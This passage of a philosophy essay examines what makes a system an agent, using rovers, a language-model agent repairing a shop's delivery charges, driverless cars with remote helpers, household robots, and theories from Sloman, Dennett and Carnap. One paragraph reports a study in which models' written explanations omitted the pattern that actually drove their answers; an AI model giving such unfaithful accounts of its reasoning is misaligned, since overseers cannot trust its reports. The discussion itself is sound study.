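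We can often do without such a rule for the boundary, because a description of what each part did stays the same wherever we draw it. One engineer may say that the remotely operated rover decided nothing, and another that the rover and its operators, taken as one system, decided to turn left. They draw the boundary in different places, but they agree that the camera took the picture, that people judged it to show a rock, and that the wheels turned as commanded.

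Choosing a goal is more difficult, because two people could agree on every movement of every part and still disagree about what the movements were for. Experiments can narrow the disagreement. If someone puts a boulder in the integrated rover's way and it finds another route to the outcrop, it becomes much less plausible that its goal was merely to drive in a certain direction. But no experiment can exclude a goal under which all outcomes are equally good, since anything the rover does will fit it. We reject that goal because it explains nothing, a judgement about explanations that isn't part of any of the measures.

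## Language-model agents and robots that rely on human helpers

Unlike a rover, a language-model agent has no body. Its parts may run on computers in different cities, and its goal is usually a sentence someone typed, so people can disagree about both its boundary and its goal. Wong (2025) complains that in much of the literature, researchers assume that artificial systems are agents and never ask how they could be.

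### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne University, describes the model by itself as a function with no memory between calls. An ordinary program turns the model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, supplying text about what has happened so far, and converting its output into actions. The program also stores notes, which often include a list of goals.

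Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent that some customers are paying for delivery twice and asks it to fix the problem. The agent's program sends this request to a language model, along with a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running tests. The model responds with a request to search for "delivery". The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. A few calls later, a test order for £20 of goods with £4 delivery comes to £28. Both the basket page and the checkout page add the charge, so the agent deletes it from the checkout page. The next ordinary order comes to £24, but a gift order comes to only £20, because gift orders skip the basket page. The agent restores the deleted line, changes the checkout page to add the charge only if the order doesn't already include it, and saves a note about gift orders.

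The agent acquires information when the program runs a test and adds the total to the text. Most of the assessment happens in the model, whose output treats the £20 total as a sign that the first repair was wrong. The agent uses the information when the program edits the file, and uses it again if the note affects a later repair.

Deciding is less straightforward. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a small program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Block's machine also picked at random, but its choice didn't depend on what the replies said, whereas the model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far, including the £20 total. The model also can't be a stored list like Block's. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of just twenty pieces, so the model has to work out most of its responses.

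That does not show that the agent compares options. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they act, which may describe two repairs and give a reason for preferring one. But the written reasons may not be what produced the choice. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Intervening gives better evidence. If someone edits the agent's note to say that gift orders do use the basket page, and the agent then makes the wrong repair, the note was helping to control what it did.

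### Which part is the candidate

The natural candidate for the system that repairs the shop is the model, the program that calls it, the notes and the tools, working together on this task. The model alone is a poor candidate because a company may use it for thousands of conversations at once, and what happens in one normally has no effect on the others. The program alone is also a poor candidate, since it does hardly any assessing. Without the program, though, the model would produce one piece of text and never receive a test result. Without notes, a long job would fail, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. The owner, who sets the task and may also approve each edit, is outside the system.

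Chalmers reaches a similar view about chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers considers four candidates for what we talk to: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, and the thread of a conversation. The hardware is unsuitable because a company may process successive messages on different machines. Chalmers settles on virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He calls them *quasi-agents* with *quasi-beliefs*, meaning roughly that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs, whether or not they really do.

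Congdon objects that Chalmers's account concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, which is what an experience is like for whoever has it. Chalmers can reply that he set such questions aside deliberately. A bigger problem here is that Block's machine also behaves as if it had beliefs, so it would have quasi-beliefs too. Chalmers gives a good account of which thing we are talking to, but a quasi-agent need not assess or decide anything itself.

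*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that these systems lack the stable identity, continuity and consistency we expect of agents, which makes it doubtful that they are agents. A repair that takes an hour needs only an hour's continuity, which the shop agent's thread and notes can supply, even if an operator copies the thread at noon and the two copies make different repairs in the afternoon. Inconsistency is a more serious problem. If the agent handled "gift orders" correctly but went wrong when a file called them "presents", it would be hard to argue that it had worked out what was wrong with the shop.

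### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 language-model agents. Each had a memory file in ordinary English. Before each call to the model, a program scored the memories for recency, importance and relevance, and gave the model the ones with the highest total scores. One agent, Isabella, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited twelve others and five came. A painter who stayed away said he was too busy preparing for a show.

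The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires. They start from the common view that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does. Beliefs carry information about the world and combine with desires to produce action. The sentences in Isabella's file play this role because the agent retrieves them, plans with them and adds to them. The painter's file also contains an aim that competes with an invitation.

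A critic could answer that the model is only writing what such a character would do, just as a novelist can decide that Emma will refuse a proposal without Emma wanting anything. But the novelist has concerns apart from Emma's, as does the Martian who controls a human body. It is not clear that a language model has any concerns apart from its character's. If it has none, the comparison with a novelist is weaker, though this does not show that the character's desires are real.

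In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the language model itself satisfies key conditions for having internal representations on several leading theories, including those based on causes and those based on functions. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the model has stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require.

Patrick Butlin, who discusses language-model agents in "The Agency in Language Agents" (2024), also proposes a standard for agency based on learning in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024). He starts from the mainstream view in psychology that people and other animals learn what to do from reward, and argues that programs that learn this way meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks programs that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead through possible actions can reasonably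 be said to act for reasons.

By that standard, much depends on how a company trained the shop agent's model. If the model learned only to predict text, it proposes a repair because people describe such repairs when they write about such faults. If the company also rewarded it for repairs that worked, it proposes this one partly because similar repairs passed their tests. Although this training is over before the shop's owner types anything, the agent can still correct an error during the task, just as the copied rover corrects its wheel count on ground it has never crossed. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a task, so only the text and the notes can record what happened with the gift order.

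van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also think the added parts are important. They argue that a language model is not yet an agent, because an agent's goals and actions have to depend on its own history, a repertoire that it can adapt, and its surroundings. They suggest combining the memory system from Park's town with modules like those of Coscientist, a program that plans chemistry experiments and runs them on laboratory equipment.

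### Barandiaran and Almendros's denial

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity from *Defining Agency* to language models, and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. A model lacks individuality because it does not produce itself and its own activity does not directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it is not the lasting source of its exchanges with people. Barandiaran and Almendros describe it as a "library-that-talks".

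The asymmetry point is weaker for the shop agent than for a chatbot. After one typed request, the agent may run for an hour, starting every search and test itself and using the results of its edits to decide what to do next. But the individuality point still applies. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves, while the model and the program run exactly as before even if the agent repairs the shop badly.

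The most serious objection to requiring self-production is that it is hard to see why a system would need to make its own parts to assess evidence or choose a route. Dennett's hibernation robot would fail this requirement if engineers had supplied all its parts and it could not make replacements, yet it might still weigh an alliance against the risk of losing its fuel. Self-production may still be necessary for the kind of autonomy that living things have.

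Barandiaran and Almendros also think that a person and a model together can produce a new form of agency, which they call *midtended*. Someone who starts an email and accepts the model's suggested ending may not have known what they would write until they saw it. The model contributes while the intention is still forming, whereas a notebook only stores thoughts its owner has already had.

### Dung's dimensions

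In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2024) gives each system a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect its surroundings, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. He reasons that existing theories of agency identify several abilities that can vary separately, so a profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. The shop agent might do well on planning but have little direct effect on the world, because it can change only files its tools can reach, whereas a thermostat directly warms a room but does no planning. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from a University of Michigan research group, also prefers several dimensions to one standard definition.

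Before we can profile a system, we have to know what counts as part of it, and Abel and colleagues would add that each score depends on where we draw that boundary. If we count the owner who approves every edit as part of the system, it plans better and acts for better reasons, but those abilities may be the owner's. Dung's account is useful for comparing systems once we have drawn the boundary, but it does not determine where the boundary should be.

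### Goals from a prompt and goals from training

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within rigid limits set by pre-programmed objectives. "Pre-programmed" fits the integrated rover better than the shop agent. Nobody planned for the agent to make the checkout page check for an existing charge, an aim it arrived at after the gift order failed. But it pursued that aim only to fulfil the owner's request, so the main goal was arguably still the owner's.

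A plumber also fixes a leak because a customer asked. The goal is also hers because she has other aims, such as earning a living and not flooding the flat below, that explain why she took the job and could make her stop. A goal in a prompt would be more like hers if something else in the agent could compete with it, as sometimes happens. For example, if the owner had asked the agent to charge for delivery twice and hide it, the model might have refused, because companies train many models to turn down dishonest requests.

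The refusal depends on training, which typically has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text. In the second, it attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates the results, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. This second stage partly resembles the training of Dretske's rat. If a state inside the model occurs when a test fails, and edits that follow it score well, that state may come to control editing because it indicates the failure. But the rat was hungry before the experiment began, whereas the model has no need that a high score satisfies. Training of this kind could therefore give the model's states meaning without making anything matter to it.

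The people who choose a system's scores do not always choose the goal it ends up with. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on a program trained in a video game where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, which no engineer wanted. But a goal is not the system's own merely because nobody else intended it, just as the table that arose by cosmic accident did not make its own decisions. The program could not discover that it was missing the coin, and it had no other aim that might have led it to reconsider.

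Children get many of their goals from their parents, so I think an outside origin is the wrong reason to deny that a goal belongs to a machine. A trained tendency that persists across tasks and can override a prompt is more plausibly the system's own than the prompt is. It still falls short of the mechanisms for creating and revising motives that Sloman wanted.

### Driverless cars with remote helpers

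A driverless car can do nearly everything for itself and still send a person a question. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies what their remote helpers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The seven replies describe these roles:

| Company | What a remote helper may do | What the helper takes over, in whole or part |
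|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Assessing |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest another course | Deciding |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Deciding |
| Nuro | Give limited input in ambiguous situations | Assessing or deciding |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Assessing or deciding |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Assessing or deciding |
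| Tesla | Advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive | Assessing and deciding, sometimes including the steering |

Tesla's helpers can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The other six companies say their helpers cannot drive the vehicles. In its letter, however, Waymo mentions a tool, then unused outside training, for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. In every case, the vehicle still gathers information through its own sensors, and the helper works from what those sensors detect.

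A small contribution from a human helper can have a large effect on what a system does. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car gathered the images, requested help and did all the driving. The helper provided only a yes-or-no assessment, at most one bit of information, and the car's decision to go followed from it.

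The companies stress that their vehicles can reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Both could be right, but about different kinds of advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A car can check for a cyclist with its own sensors. It is less able to check an answer about the bus when it asked because its own assessment was uncertain. A car that can reject advice therefore makes its own decision only to the extent that it can judge the advice for itself.

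None of the seven companies would disclose how often helpers intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, so they could not be steering most of the fleet. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a helper answers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The drop suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but it does not show how often they need help with anything else.

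These cars are much closer to Perseverance than to the remotely operated rover. A helper who answers one question and moves on to another car is like a passer-by giving directions. Even after a collision with a pedestrian, described in another NTSB report, a helper chose a place at the kerb for a Waymo car to go and gave it directions, but on Waymo's account of its system the car would still have done the driving.

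### Household robots under remote control

Some household robots depend on people much more. The company 1X launched a humanoid robot called NEO in October 2025. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO does basic tasks by itself, and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it does not know.

*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, explains that the expert who "guides" NEO sees the home through cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In an early demonstration for journalists, a person controlled all of NEO's movements as it took more than a minute to fetch water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The owner must approve each session with the expert, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the expert is connected.

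During a session, NEO's cameras still acquire information, but the expert judges where the plate is, decides where to put it and moves the robot's hand there. If onboard software keeps the robot upright, NEO does about as much for itself as the guided rat did by managing its own footing, but unlike the rat, it has no preferences for the expert to influence. When the session ends and NEO waters a plant by itself, the expert no longer controls it, so whether NEO makes its own decisions can change during the day. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive acknowledged that remote operators would do most of the work at first.

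1X also uses the sessions as training data, so operators help shape how NEO acts later, somewhat as a designer would. This doesn't necessarily make NEO's later decisions the operator's. If NEO could only replay an operator's movements, it would resemble the lookup-table rover. But to load a dishwasher that no operator has shown it, NEO has to work out for itself where the plates will fit.

A rival company, Figure, has tested for this kind of transfer. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes not used in their training. They completed 56% of whole tasks, compared with 9% for a similar system without the company's pretraining on human behaviour. These are Figure's own results and had not been independently reviewed. If they are accurate, the robots were not just replaying recorded movements, since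 the rooms and objects were new to them. The failures show that the robots often judged or moved badly, but they are not evidence that a person was making the judgments for them.

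## Whether the requirements can be stated exactly

The household robot NEO may water a plant by itself in the morning and spend the afternoon under a remote expert's control. Two people can agree about everything that happened that day and still disagree about whether NEO is an agent. One of them may have misunderstood the requirements for being an agent, or the word may have no exact requirements, in which case neither is mistaken.

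### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The strictest kind of answer is a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Criminal law contains many such lists. To convict a man of receiving a stolen bicycle, a jury may have to find that he had the bicycle, that someone had stolen it earlier, and that he knew this. He is guilty only if all three are true, and the jury doesn't need to find anything else to convict him.

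The standard philosophical account of agency has a similar form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes it, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and actions are intentional because of the mental states that cause them. This is clear enough, but some beings that cannot act intentionally still seem to be agents, and Frankfurt's spider is probably one of them.

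A list can also have an exact form but contain vague terms. Jurors who accept the three conditions may still disagree about whether a man *knew* the bicycle was stolen if he suspected it and avoided asking. Likewise, a definition of agency that uses the word "deciding" is only as exact as that word.

### Sloman's cluster argument

Sloman thinks that looking for such a list is fruitless in the case of understanding. He treats understanding as a *cluster concept*, which means that it is tied to a set of features of which different cases have different subsets, none of them the defining one. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

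1. An ordinary word such as "understand" names a mixed set of capacities, among them correcting errors, drawing inferences and forming goals.
2. Different people, animals and machines have different subsets of these capacities.
3. Nothing about the ordinary concept makes any one subset the right one.
4. So there is no answer to the question of which capacities *real* understanding requires.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Sloman (2002) supports in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* with the case of stroke patients. A healthy speaker understands language, and a patient who has lost every ability to interpret it does not. But many patients have lost only some of these abilities. Nobody has ever needed to decide which losses mean that a patient no longer understands language, so past usage gives us no basis for deciding now. Sloman compares the dispute to an argument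 over whether a circle is an ellipse, a claim that is useful to mathematicians but not to wheel-makers. He would rather describe what a patient can do. For example, relatives need to be told whether a patient knows what is happening around him but can no longer care about it, or cares but cannot know.

Sloman also rejects the idea that understanding is a matter of degree, like height. Genes cannot vary continuously, and any period of evolution contains a finite number of generations, so species change in steps. Programs also change in steps, since no working program contains half of a conditional instruction. One large step in evolution is the appearance of mechanisms for considering the consequences of possible actions, which insects may lack. Another is the appearance of mechanisms that monitor and redirect the animal's own thinking, which rats may lack. There are therefore many real boundaries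 between a flea and a chimpanzee, and the word "awareness" does not identify any particular one.

This matters because we could rank systems on a single scale, but if there are many separate steps, two systems can each have something the other lacks. A rat wants food but cannot read an instruction, while the shop agent can follow one but, as far as anyone can tell, wants nothing. We can't sensibly ask which of them understands more until we say what we want to know.

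Sloman distinguishes emotions by the mechanisms they require, rather than treating emotion as a single thing. Some kinds of fear need only mechanisms that react to what is in front of the animal. Apprehension also needs the ability to imagine what might happen. Grief, in his theory, disrupts a person's control over their own thoughts, so only a creature with such control can grieve. Whether an animal can grieve then becomes an empirical question about how its mind works, though Sloman admits that it may be very hard to answer.

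He may exaggerate how much of the variation comes in jumps. Discrete genes do not guarantee discrete abilities, and he accepts that some quantities vary smoothly. Training an artificial neural network, for example, adjusts many numbers slightly at a time, and the network may go from correcting one error in a hundred to correcting ninety-nine without anybody adding a part. But it can improve at correcting errors without getting better at planning, so smooth change does not justify returning to a single scale.

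### What vagueness leaves intact

The first two premises do not establish the third, because a varied group can still have something in common. Penguins cannot fly and many cuckoos build no nests, but every species of bird has feathers. Sloman's stroke patients show only that the boundary is unclear among people who already have many of the relevant abilities.

A concept with an unclear boundary can still have exact necessary conditions. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, describes a vague concept as one that picks out a category with no clearly defined boundary. "Tall" is a standard example. "Orphan" is also vague, because an orphan is a child whose parents are dead and childhood does not end at an exact moment. But nobody whose parents are both alive is an orphan, whatever their age. Similarly, it may be unclear how much a system has to work out for itself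 before it counts as deciding, but a glove puppet clearly doesn't decide anything, because it works out nothing for itself.

Sloman himself treats at least one condition as necessary. On his account, a state that has no effects within a system cannot mean anything to that system, whatever else the system is like. He is certain that a filing cabinet understands nothing, because its contents make no difference to anything it does, and not because it meets too few requirements on a list.

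His argument is therefore strong against a claim to have found all the requirements for understanding, but weak against a claim to have found one of them.

### Recognising cases by their likeness

We could try to work from clear examples instead of a definition. A dog following a scent acts on information of its own and a filing cabinet does not, so perhaps we can classify a new system by which of the two it resembles more. People learn many ordinary words in roughly this way.

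However, things resemble each other only in certain respects. A whale is like a cod in its shape and where it lives, and like a cow in how it breathes and feeds its young. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, describe learning processes that change the features by which a learner compares things, so that new similarities replace old ones. A child who has just found out about lungs may move the whale from the cod's group to the cow's, though the whale looks the same.

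Sloman does not think that recognising examples is enough either. Anyone who sees a flash and hears a bang at the same moment can recognise simultaneity, yet Einstein showed that people did not know what it meant for two distant events to be simultaneous. Sloman proposes developing a theory of how a system works and then drawing the distinctions that the theory makes possible. Physicists did this with matter when they kept the word "carbon" but learned to distinguish its isotopes, which nobody could have defined before there was a theory of the atom. He expects the study of minds to need many families of concepts, rather than the single family physics has, because there are many kinds of mind and only one physical universe.

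Examples are least helpful for new kinds of system. The shop agent resembles a person in that it can write out its reasons for a repair, but it resembles a filing cabinet in that nothing happens to it if the shop goes bankrupt. Counting similarities will not settle which matters more.

The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds may explain why examples work better for animals. In the late 1980s he proposed that many natural kinds are groups of features that tend to occur together because some mechanism links them. Robins share a song, a shape and a red breast because they descend from common ancestors and breed with one another. No single feature is essential, so we can still expect a robin with a pale breast to sing like other robins. Sensing, wanting, learning and coordinated movement might form such a group in animals, because each animal has one body to feed and protect, and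 natural selection removes animals whose senses do not serve their needs. So if an unfamiliar animal dodges a net, we can guess that it also gets hungry.

That guess is not safe for a machine that dodges, because it lacks the mechanism that holds these features together in animals, and engineers can build any one of them without the rest. There may well be a natural kind that covers dogs and spiders, but finding it would not tell us how to classify a rover that has half of the features. Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that the theory should not be read as a definition of natural kinds, as philosophers often read it. In his view, some natural kinds consist of such clusters, but being a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. Electrons, for example, seem to be as good a natural kind as any, though no mechanism has to keep their charge and mass together.

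### Dennett's test of prediction

We can predict what a system will do from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, calls this third strategy adopting the *intentional stance*. It can be applied to an unfamiliar system without a list of required features, and the system need not resemble an animal. In an earlier essay, "True Believers" (1981), he argued that if the strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way.

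The obvious worry, which Dennett raised himself, is that the strategy works too easily. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But we knew that without mentioning its beliefs, so the strategy gained us nothing. The strategy is much more useful for predicting what people do. If a woman asks her husband over the phone to bring wine because his boss is coming to dinner, we can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew the position of every particle would need an immense calculation to predict that, and would still miss the pattern that made it easy for us.

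Sloman objects that Dennett ignores how the behaviour is produced. When we credit a friend, an enemy or a colleague with understanding, we rely on them to cope with situations that nobody has tried yet. No finite run of successful predictions justifies that reliance, as the lookup table shows. Sloman thought that the more flexible AI programs of 1985 had the same weakness to a lesser degree, since they could do well on one set of stories and fail badly on the next. He recommends finding out whether a system has the right design before trusting it.

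Dennett could accept this as advice about evidence. If the table breaks down tomorrow, the intentional stance does not reliably predict its behaviour, so he need not call it a believer. But he cannot give the same answer about Block's machine, which never breaks down during its hour.

Predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it also doesn't show whose decisions guide it. We can predict the remotely operated rover's movements well by treating it as wanting to photograph the outcrop and believing that a rock is in the way, and we can predict the integrated rover's movements equally well in the same terms. These predictions show that somebody's beliefs and goals are guiding the wheels, but not whether they belong to the rover or to people on Earth. To find out, we would have to cut the radio link and see which rover carried on, and we would then be investigating how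 the behaviour is produced, as Sloman said we must.

### One definition, revised case by case

A simple attempt at an exact definition is that *a system acts on information of its own if and only if it has a state that depends on its circumstances and changes what it does.* This definition excludes the filing cabinet, but the remotely operated rover satisfies it. The picture in the rover's camera depends on the rock and, through the people who operate it from Earth, affects how its wheels turn.

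We can add the requirement that *no separate agent interprets the state or chooses the response at the time*. The remotely operated rover fails this requirement. The Waymo car that asked a human helper about a school bus fails it only for the bus, because it was keeping in its lane without help. So the definition has to apply to a system's use of a particular piece of information, not to the system as a whole.

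The lookup-table rover satisfies the current definition. Deleting the words "at the time" would exclude it, because engineers chose the responses before launch, but would still admit an identical table that arose by accident. A better change, which excludes both tables, is to add that *the system works out its response from that state together with other information, instead of finding the response ready-made*.

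A thermostat still qualifies, because it subtracts the temperature of the room from the temperature on the dial. So does the divided rover, if its wheel controller combines the signal from the bumper with the speed of the wheels. We can exclude both by requiring that *information relevant to the system's other aims can change the response, and that the response determines what the system as a whole does*. The thermostat fails because it regulates only one thing, and the divided rover fails because no information about the cold or the camera can reach its wheels. A dog still qualifies, as does a bacterium that balances an attractive chemical against a repellent one. A mutant bacterium with only one working receptor would not, though some biologists will think it should.

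A smart thermostat that balances the warmth of a house against the price of electricity satisfies every condition so far, if warmth and economy are its aims. Most people would say these aims are the householder's. The definition therefore needs a condition for when an aim is the system's own, but different cases suggest conflicting conditions. One such case is a guard bee, which dies if it stings a bear to defend the hive and would live if it did not.

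| An aim is the system's own if... | Bacterium | Guard bee | Smart thermostat | Integrated rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure leaves the system worse off | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| The aim stays with the system when outside parties change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system can revise the aim | No | Probably not | No | No |
| No designer chose the aim | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The condition that no designer chose the system's aim includes the bacterium and the bee and excludes the thermostat. But it would also exclude a bacterium that chemists assembled molecule by molecule to their own plan, even if it found sugar as well as any other. It would be odd to say that this bacterium was acting on somebody else's information. We could include it by saying that an aim is the system's own if either no designer chose it or failure leaves the system worse off. This would still exclude an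 artificial guard bee exactly like the natural ones, and we would still have no reason why two such different facts should each be enough.

The remaining conditions exclude the filing cabinet, the remotely operated rover, the lookup table and the divided rover, each for a reason we can state. They are not perfectly exact, because "separate agent" and "works out" both have unclear cases. A Martian may have known no body but the one it controls, and a program can look up part of an answer and calculate the rest. Such cases are rare, like that of the teenager who may or may not still be an orphan. The trouble over aims is different, because people could understand all four conditions in the table and agree on every detail about the bacterium, the bee and the thermostat, yet still choose different conditions.

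### Definitions for a stated purpose

That choice is easier for someone who knows what the definition is for. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method called *explication*, which he defined as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his best-known example, people once used the word "fish" for whales as well as cod. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales because they could make many more true generalisations about the remaining animals, not because they had discovered that the old use was false. Carnap wanted a new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple, and he would accept less similarity to make it more fruitful.

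With this method, different people can reasonably pick different rows of the table. An engineer who needs to know what a rover will do when its radio fails should ask which aims the rover keeps. A biologist studying how life began to regulate itself will be more interested in whether failure leaves a system worse off. A court deciding whom to blame for an accident may need to know who chose the aim. Sloman similarly remarks that different purposes may need different boundaries.

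In *Carnap on concept determination*, Justus (2011) recommends explication as an alternative to analysing concepts by intuition, whose authority experimental philosophers have helped to undermine. The worked definition above is open to their criticism, because several of its revisions depended on untested assumptions about what most people would say about cases such as smart thermostats and artificial bees.

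Buehler uses explication to connect philosophy with psychology. He says that an explication need not state a necessary condition or even cover every actual case, as long as it deepens our understanding of the concept. A *constitutive* explication is stronger because it does state a necessary condition. His claim that central executive control realises guidance of visual attention in primates is of the weaker kind, and he only conjectures that such control partly constitutes guidance. The later *Explicating agency* makes a stronger claim about a narrower group, that the executive system constitutes the human capacity to guide visual attention. That claim is exact enough that psychologists could refute it by finding people who guide their attention without any executive control.

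To state the requirements exactly, someone has to settle in advance what was in dispute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can calculate how much information a system needs only after choosing what counts as its survival. If two people disagree about whether a rover's aims are its own, one of them can choose a definition that makes them right, but the other will feel that the subject has changed. P. F. Strawson made this complaint against Carnap in 1963, comparing Carnap's approach to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart.

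Strawson's complaint is fair when the new concept leaves out something in the ordinary one. An engineer who defined "deciding" as "switching between outputs" would lose the difference between the remotely operated rover and the integrated one, which people recognise and can explain. The complaint is less fair when applied to who owns an aim. If ordinary usage does not determine which of the four conditions is correct, someone who chooses one for a purpose has not overlooked a better answer.

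### The ethical question

People want a boundary partly to decide how to treat what falls on either side of it. Sloman thinks this question of treatment is what remains when we stop arguing about words. Even after we have fully described how a machine resembles and differs from a human being, people will still want to know whether it *really* feels pain. They attend to a pain of their own and ask whether the machine has *this*.

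He compares them to someone who points at a spot in the air and asks whether his finger will be in *this* place in five minutes. The Earth will have turned and moved along its orbit, so the question has no answer until he says what the place is measured against. A place is only a set of relations between things, with no lasting identity of its own. Sloman believes the same is true of the pain. In his view the question about the machine looks factual but is ultimately ethical, and requires "a practical decision" about how to treat such machines rather than an answer.

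The comparison will not persuade someone who thinks that a pain is either there or not. *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything, argues that conscious states cannot meet some of them, and concludes that the concepts of a conscious state and a conscious creature are both sharp. If so, whether a machine is conscious is a question of fact that we cannot settle by decision. But we might fail to conceive of a borderline case only because our imagination is limited. We can hardly imagine from the inside what it would be like to be barely conscious, but this is weak evidence that no creature or machine could be in that state.

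Even if Sloman is right, facts still bear on the decision. One of his examples is whether a newborn baby can feel pain, a question he would replace with questions about which types of pain are possible at each stage of development. Until the 1980s many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a small trial in which premature babies given the painkiller fentanyl during surgery had weaker hormonal stress responses and fewer complications than those who were not. Doctors could act on that result without first agreeing on what pain is.

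They could do so because everybody already accepted that complications are bad for a baby. Nobody has a comparable measure for a machine. If the integrated rover's battery freezes overnight, the engineers can say exactly what has broken, but not whether the failure is bad for the rover or only for them. So anyone who uses the first row of the table to ask whether failure leaves a system worse off has to address part of Sloman's ethical question to apply the definition.
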